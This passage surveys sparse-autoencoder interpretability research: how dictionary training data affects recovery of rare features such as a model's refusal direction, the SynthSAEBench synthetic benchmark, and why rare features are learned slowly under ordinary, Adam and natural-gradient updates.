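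Kissane and colleagues suspect that the Pile contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful instructions, too few to justify using one of the dictionary's 32,768 latents for them. They didn't count how often either occurs. They also trained only one dictionary on each dataset, so chance could account for some of the difference. The amount of training text probably doesn't explain the difference, because a third dictionary, trained on 100 million tokens of instructions without the replies, also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the general one did with 400 million.

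### The model's data or the dictionary's?

The refusal experiment answers the question the Claude study left open, but only for one feature. The model had the direction, the general dictionary represented it poorly, and changing the dictionary's training text was enough to fix that. The physics and biological weapons results support the same conclusion, but their tests were weaker.

Kissane and colleagues also compared the effect of a dictionary's training text with the effect of the model's chat training. They trained dictionaries on the chat version of Qwen and on the base version, which hadn't yet been trained as a chatbot. A base-model dictionary trained on chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than a chat-model dictionary trained on general text, so the training text mattered more for this feature.

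The model's own training data may still matter. The base and chat versions share the same original training, and the experiment didn't vary how often the model saw harmful instructions during that training. Measuring both effects properly would require training several models on different amounts of, say, chemistry text, then training several dictionaries on each model.

Changing the training text both supplies more examples of a concept and gives the concept a larger share of the average loss. The tilted loss partly separates these effects because it changes the weights but not the text. In the children's stories, reweighting alone lowered the error on rare tokens, so at least part of their disadvantage came from their small share of the average loss. In the physics experiment, the selected text came from the same collection as the dictionary's original training text, which also suggests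 that more weight can help without a new source of examples.

### Choosing what to favour

Every method that changes the training text requires researchers to choose a subject first. This doesn't take a large labelled dataset, as five biographies were a large enough seed in the gender experiment. But Muhamed and colleagues warn that an unrepresentative seed can leave out relevant concepts, and a seed about physics won't help with rare concepts in law.

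Training on very narrow text might also waste latents. In the comments on *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a reader asked whether a dataset could be too narrow. The reply was a guess that a dictionary with few concepts to learn would use its spare latents for niche combinations of features.

*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) describes a radiology model's dictionary, which was trained only on chest X-rays and their reports. Among the 61 latents with the most reliable descriptions, there were seven apparent repetitions, including two latents for an elevated hemidiaphragm (a raised half of the diaphragm). Only 1.8% of the 16,384 latents had descriptions that predicted well when the latent fired, and 46% scored below random guessing. The language model that wrote the descriptions saw only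 the text and not the X-rays, which may have lowered the scores. Still, training on the right domain doesn't guarantee latents that people can understand.

If researchers can already name a concept and collect examples of it, they may not need an SAE to find it. For example, researchers found the refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones. An SAE is most useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, and a hand-picked training mix is least likely to favour those concepts.

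## Synthetic activations: slow learning of rare features when there is room for all

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so a dictionary that lacks a rare one may have too few latents. Researchers can rule this out by using synthetic activations. They choose the features and how often each one appears, add them up into vectors that resemble a model's activations, and give the dictionary exactly one latent per feature. By the allocation argument, the best dictionary of that size would usually include every feature, however rare, so any features still missing after training need another explanation.

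### A benchmark with known features

David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso built *SynthSAEBench* to test SAEs on data with known features. Its standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each sample takes the place of a token and has about 34 active features on average. The most common feature appears on 40% of samples and the rarest on 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Frequency falls more gently with rank than under Zipf's law.

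To make a sample, the generator selects which features are active. It then draws a strength for each, usually around 4 or 5, multiplies each feature's direction by its strength, and adds the results. Every feature is therefore a single direction, as most SAE work assumes.

The data also imitates some of the structure of language. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees, in which a specific feature can be active only when its more general parent is, just as every golden retriever is a dog. At most one child of each parent can be active at a time. The feature directions also overlap, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 between a feature and its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

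Real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to include in synthetic data. The documentation for *SynthSAEBench* presents it as a complement to tests on language models, on the grounds that an SAE design that can't recover features under its synthetic conditions has little chance on a real model.

### Scoring a dictionary against the truth

To measure recovery, the benchmark pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that maximize the total similarity between their directions, and then averages the similarity over the pairs. A separate score, uniqueness, falls when several latents are closest to the same feature.

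A latent can have the right direction and still fire on the wrong samples, so the benchmark also treats each latent as a detector for its feature and computes an F1 score. The same number of false positives lowers this score much more when the feature is rare. Suppose a feature appears in 500 of a million samples, and its latent fires on 400 of those and on 400 samples without the feature. Its precision is 50%, its recall is 80%, and its F1 is 0.62. For a feature that appears in 400,000 samples, the same recall and the same 400 false positives give an F1 of 0.89.

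Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend dictionaries of 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect dictionaries for language models to also be too small to have a latent for every feature. No dictionary of this size had an average F1 much above 0.88. Linear classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect these features almost perfectly, but the SAEs don't use all of it.

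The benchmark also helps show whether a latent that rarely fires is broken or represents something rare. When BatchTopK dictionaries were limited to an average of 15 active latents per sample, they had more dead latents, even with the auxiliary loss that revives them. Many of these latents still fired occasionally, but far less often than the test for dead latents required. They almost certainly don't represent rare features, since the rarest feature in the data appears on about one sample in 2,000. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that training had settled on a poor solution. This supports the view of Bricken and colleagues that the group of very rarely firing latents they found was mostly an artifact of training.

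The best scores at this size came from Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and others introduced in 2025. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct each activation several times, using only the first m latents each time:

$$L = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2, \qquad m = 128,\ 512,\ 2048,\ 4096$$

The first 128 latents contribute to all four reconstructions, while the last 2,048 contribute only to the largest. A latent for a common feature therefore lowers the loss most if it is near the front, and rare features tend to get latents near the back. The smaller reconstructions also have to use general latents at the front without the more specific ones further back. This discourages feature absorption and probably explains why the design does well on data with family trees.

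Matryoshka dictionaries had even more dead latents than BatchTopK ones when few latents could fire. The first 128 latents alone leave a much larger residual than the full dictionary does, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each nested dictionary its own auxiliary loss for its dead latents. This reduced the number of dead latents, but some remained.

### Why a rare feature's direction changes slowly

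A feature can be slow to learn even when it has a latent to itself. Suppose a feature is active with strength 1 on a fraction p of samples, and its direction d* is orthogonal to everything else. A latent fires on exactly those samples, also with strength 1, but its decoder direction d is wrong. The loss is half the squared error, which keeps a factor of 2 out of the formulas.

When the feature is active, the gradient for the decoder direction is d − d*. When it is absent, the latent is silent and the gradient is zero. The average over all samples is

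$$p\,(d - d^*)$$

so gradient descent with step size η multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηp at each step. After t steps, the error has shrunk by a factor of roughly $e^{-\eta p t}$.

With η at 0.1, a feature that appears on 40% of samples needs about 17 steps to halve its error, one that appears on 0.05% needs about 14,000, and one that appears on one in a million needs about 7 million. A larger step size speeds up all of them equally, but when ηp passes 2, each step overshoots so far that the error grows. For the feature on 40% of samples, this happens once η passes 5.

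Vafaii and colleagues prove a version of this for a whole dictionary (their Theorem 4.2). They treat each latent as either on or off, take one batch of samples, and hold fixed which latents fire and how confidently. Let D be the dictionary, with one decoder direction per column, and D* the dictionary that would fit this batch best. E is a matrix that records how often latents fire. Its diagonal entries are the latents' own frequencies, and the entry for latents i and j is how often they fire together. Under ordinary gradient descent, in very small steps, the dictionary changes at the rate

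$$\dot{D} = -\eta\,(D - D^*)\,E$$

The slowest part of the dictionary then takes at least $p_{\max}/p_{\min}$ times as long as the fastest to reduce its error by the same fraction, where $p_{\max}$ and $p_{\min}$ are the frequencies of the most and least common latents.

A different kind of update, the natural gradient, removes this difference. It divides the gradient by the Fisher information, which measures how much the model's predictions change when a weight changes slightly. Changing a direction that the model rarely uses affects few predictions, so its Fisher information is roughly proportional to p. Division cancels the p in the gradient, and every direction improves at the same rate:

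$$\dot{D} = -\eta\,(D - D^*)$$

The theorem also requires the model's prior over which latents fire, alone and together, to match the firing pattern it infers from the batch. If the two differ by at most 20% in every direction, the error still shrinks at 80% of the ideal rate or faster.

### How much Adam helps

Most SAEs use neither of these updates. They use Adam, which divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. Near the right answer, this average is mostly noise. For a feature with frequency p and a batch of B samples, it is proportional to p/B. The gradient is proportional to p, so the speed of learning is proportional to

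$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{p/B}} = \sqrt{pB}$$

With Adam, the gap in learning time therefore scales with the square root of the ratio of frequencies, not the ratio itself. If 16,384 features follow Zipf's law, the rarest is 16,384 times less common than the most common. Its direction takes at least 16,384 times as long to learn with ordinary gradient descent, and at least 128 times as long with Adam. The table applies the same formulas to the benchmark and to a range of frequencies that ends at the threshold for the largest Claude dictionary.

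| Range of frequencies | Minimum slowdown, ordinary gradient | Minimum slowdown, Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.0005 (the benchmark) | 800 times | 28 times |
| 16,384 features under Zipf's law | 16,384 times | 128 times |
| 0.1 to 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ (the Claude threshold) | 1.2 million times | 1,100 times |

The result for Adam assumes that Adam's running averages stay at their long-run values and that the correct firings are already known. In a real SAE, the encoder must learn when a latent should fire while the decoder learns the feature's direction. If a latent fires on only a tenth of its feature's occurrences, the ordinary gradient is another ten times smaller. The slowdown early in training could therefore be much larger than the table suggests.

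The natural gradient also can't replace missing examples. Under the theorem, all directions move at the same speed toward the best dictionary for the current batch, which may differ from the best one for the data as a whole. In a batch of 2,048 samples, the benchmark's rarest feature appears about once on average and is absent 36% of the time. A feature at the Claude threshold would appear in about one batch in 5,700. Moving quickly toward the best fit for batches without the feature wouldn't help the SAE learn it, and could disturb what the SAE had already learned about it.

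### BeFOND and overlapping features

Vafaii and colleagues built an SAE called BeFOND that uses natural gradients both to learn the dictionary and to decide which latents fire. It has no encoder. For each activation vector x, it starts with a small probability that each latent is on and revises these probabilities over many rounds. If $r_j$ is the current probability that latent j is on, the evidence for latent i is

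$$d_i \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\|d_i\|^2 - \sum_{j \neq i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, r_j$$

assuming noise of a standard size. The sum removes the part of the match with x that other latents already account for, a process known as explaining away.

In their example, a wet lawn could be due to rain or a sprinkler, each with a prior probability of 10%. When the roof is halfway between wet and dry, the two causes are equally likely, at 29% each. When the roof is fully wet, the probability of rain rises to 96% and that of the sprinkler falls to 3%, although the lawn is still just as wet.

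An ordinary encoder measures the input along one fixed direction per latent. Vafaii and colleagues prove that no such encoder can compute the exact probabilities when features overlap, and the proof covers ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold. In the wet-roof example, the best such encoder still gives the sprinkler a 6% chance, while BeFOND's method gives it 2%.

Explaining away, in which latents suppress one another, should matter most for rare features, since mistaken firings harm their latents most. When Vafaii and colleagues reduced the benchmark to 256 dimensions, which makes features overlap more, average recovery was 0.28 without this suppression and 0.69 with it. However, these dictionaries had only 4,096 latents, and the scores aren't broken down by frequency.

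### One latent for every feature

In the full-width experiment, Vafaii and colleagues trained dictionaries of several designs on about 200 million samples. Each dictionary had 16,384 latents, one for every feature in the benchmark. "Rare F1" in the table is the average F1 for the rarest quarter of the features. Unlike the benchmark's usual score, it includes features that no latent represents well.

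| Design | Recovery | F1, all features | Rare F1 | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 5,159 |
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 149 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 570 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 2 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0 or 1 |

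These are averages over three training runs. The three designs at the top did badly even though they had enough latents for every feature, and they did worse on rare features than on features in general. So a shortage of latents can't be the only reason SAEs miss rare features.

Dead latents explain part of the failure. Half of the JumpReLU dictionary was dead, which could account for every missing rare feature and many others. In BatchTopK, however, most latents for rare features were alive but inaccurate. Even if all 1,672 of its dead latents belonged to the rarest quarter, they would account for only 41% of the 4,096 features there. If the remaining latents had worked perfectly, Rare F1 would have been 0.59, about twice the actual score.

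The team then tried to improve the three weakest designs, following settings Chanin had already published. For JumpReLU and Matryoshka, they resampled dead latents every 2,500 steps over the first 80% of training. They pointed each resampled latent along a residual, whereas the 2023 method used a whole activation vector.

For BatchTopK, they used a rule called MinFire. In every batch, it first reserves a place for each latent's strongest positive activation, then gives the remaining places to the strongest activations overall. Every latent with a positive activation therefore gets a gradient. But the rarest feature is absent from about 60% of batches of 1,024 samples, so its latent's reserved place often goes to a sample without the feature. They switched to ordinary BatchTopK for the last tenth of training.

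| Design | Rare F1 before | Rare F1 after | F1 for all features, after | Dead latents, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 367 |
| BatchTopK | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 504 |
| Matryoshka | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 495 |

Vafaii and colleagues also divided the features into fifths by frequency. The changes improved the results even for rare features, and BeFOND still had the highest score and recovered the largest share of features in every fifth. They counted a feature as recovered if its matching latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8.

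Resampling may explain less of the improvement in the table than it appears to, because each improved dictionary comes from a single training run and several settings changed at once. All three runs also lowered the learning rate toward the end of training. The average number of active latents changed as well, which may have mattered most for Matryoshka. Its original version allowed an average of only 20 latents to fire per sample, although about 34 features were active, so it had to miss at least 40% of feature occurrences. The new version allowed 35.

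### Is slow learning the cause?

Matching pursuit and the improved Matryoshka dictionary, which used Adam, both did slightly better on the rarest quarter of features than on features in general. A 28-fold slowdown evidently doesn't prevent an SAE from learning the benchmark's rarest features, which appear about 100,000 times each in 200 million samples. At these frequencies, the original dictionaries probably failed for other reasons as well.

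Matching pursuit and the mean-field method both did much better on rare features than the original BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries. One likely reason is how they choose which latents fire. Matching pursuit takes the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what is left. The mean-field method, which learns its dictionary with Adam, also revises its choices over several rounds. BatchTopK and JumpReLU do not revise their choices.

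But better selection doesn't guarantee better features. In the standard benchmark with 4,096 latents, matching pursuit had the lowest reconstruction error but poor F1 scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that as overlap increased, its reconstruction improved while its latents matched the true features less well. They conclude that it was using accidental overlaps to lower the error. With too few latents, it may have had to reconstruct missing features from the wrong directions, which a full-width dictionary can avoid.

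Changing BeFOND's own updates gives more direct evidence for slow learning. Vafaii and colleagues compared a version that used natural gradients for both inference and learning with one that used ordinary gradients only to learn the dictionary and one that used them throughout. With natural gradients for both, Rare F1 reached 0.28 after 1,000 updates, or about 2 million samples. The other two versions scored lower even after 100,000 updates.

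The first alternative was meant to differ only in its learning rule, so this result fits the theorem. However, the team tuned each version separately, with different learning rates and priors, which can also affect how quickly a model learns. The experiment also compares natural gradients with ordinary ones, whereas most SAEs use Adam. The mean-field dictionary used Adam and scored 0.73 on rare features, but it differs from BeFOND in several other ways, so the gap between 0.73 and 0.95 doesn't isolate Adam's effect.

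The data may also suit BeFOND, because its latents are either on or off during inference and the benchmark's features have fairly constant strengths. Vafaii and colleagues removed one source of variation by turning off a rule in the standard benchmark that makes a specific feature stronger or weaker along with its parent. They designed BeFOND and ran the comparison themselves, and Chanin co-authored both the method and the benchmark. An independent test on features of widely varying strength would show whether the advantage is general.

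### Overlap changes which design keeps latents alive

In another experiment, Vafaii and colleagues kept the 16,384 features but changed the number of dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. The dictionaries had 4,096 latents, so there wasn't room for every feature. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Dimensions | Dead, JumpReLU | Dead, BatchTopK | Recovery, JumpReLU | Recovery, BatchTopK |
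|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 0 | 200 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 75 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 768 | 1 | 45 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 512 | 2 | 43 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 384 | 88 | 65 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 256 | 1,235 | 162 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

In 512 dimensions or more, JumpReLU had almost no dead latents, while BatchTopK had dozens or hundreds. In 384 and 256 dimensions, BatchTopK had fewer. In 256 dimensions, 30% of JumpReLU's latents were dead, compared with 4% of BatchTopK's. This could be because overlap raises JumpReLU's learned thresholds, sometimes so high that a latent never fires. BatchTopK has an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents, which the usual JumpReLU recipe lacks.

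JumpReLU recovered features better in 256 dimensions despite its dead latents, so a low count of dead latents doesn't reliably indicate that the remaining ones are good.

Dictionary size also matters. In 768 dimensions, JumpReLU had about one dead latent out of 4,096, but in the full-width experiment it had 8,092 out of 16,384. The second dictionary was four times as large but had only about twice as many live latents. The two experiments may have used different sparsity settings, but the pattern resembles the Claude dictionaries, where many of the added latents also died. A design with few dead latents in one experiment may have many more in a larger dictionary or on a model whose features overlap more.

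### Whether rare latents reappear in a second run

In a language model, researchers can't check latents against the true features, but they can train a second dictionary and see whether the same latents appear. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) did this with TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents, trained on 500 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160M and differing only in their random starting points. They paired the latents from two runs and measured the cosine similarity between each pair's decoder directions.

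| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

As in the earlier comparison of dictionaries for this model, common latents reappeared much more reliably than rare ones. Less similar pairs also seemed to differ more in meaning. A language model compared automatically written descriptions of the paired latents and scored each pair from 1 to 10. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. Many of the rarest latents probably represent different things in different runs.

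Slow learning would produce this result. A latent in the rarest group fired between 50 and 1,200 times in 500 million tokens, so its direction may still have been close to its starting point. In a BatchTopK dictionary, similarity between runs was still rising after 250,000 steps, and Song and colleagues suggest that longer training might raise it further.

Other causes could produce the same pattern. In one experiment on artificial data, a dictionary had 160 latents for 80 equally common features. Its latents matched the true features with a score of 0.95, but matched those of another run with a score of only 0.77. When there are more latents than features, several latents can match the same feature well, and different runs can end up with different sets of latents. Low agreement between runs therefore doesn't prove that either dictionary is wrong.

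Having too few latents also lowers agreement. Song and colleagues simulated this with 800 features and only 80 latents. The features were split into ten equal groups whose frequencies followed Zipf's law. The number of latents per group was roughly proportional to the group's frequency raised to the power 1.4. At that rate, the most common group would get about 38 latents and the rarest would get one or two. The Pythia result could reflect a shortage like this, slow learning, or both.

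### Features rarer than the benchmark's

The benchmark's rarest feature appears 500 times per million samples, which would put it in the middle row of the Pythia table. It is about 5,900 times more common than a concept at the threshold of the largest Claude dictionary. The full-width experiment shows that SAEs can neglect features that are only moderately rare, even when there is a latent for every feature. It doesn't show how much worse this neglect becomes at the frequencies where the Claude dictionaries missed chemical elements.

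Some of the improvements might not work at those frequencies. The improved Matryoshka dictionary resampled any latent that hadn't fired for 100 steps, or about 100,000 samples. The benchmark's rarest feature appears about 50 times in that period, so a latent that has learned it is almost certain to survive. A latent that fires at random on one token in 11.7 million would not fire at all in 99% of such periods, and resampling would erase it.

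Vafaii and colleagues also tested BeFOND on Gemma-2-2B, using 524,288 latents. After training on only about 6 million tokens, its best single latent for a labelled concept predicted the label as accurately as the best one from the Gemma Scope dictionary of the same size, which had trained on 8 billion tokens. This is a comparison of tokens rather than computing time, and BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK over the part of training that the team timed. The result also can't have depended on features as rare as those at the Claude threshold, because such a feature would be expected to appear only about 0.5 times in 6 million tokens.
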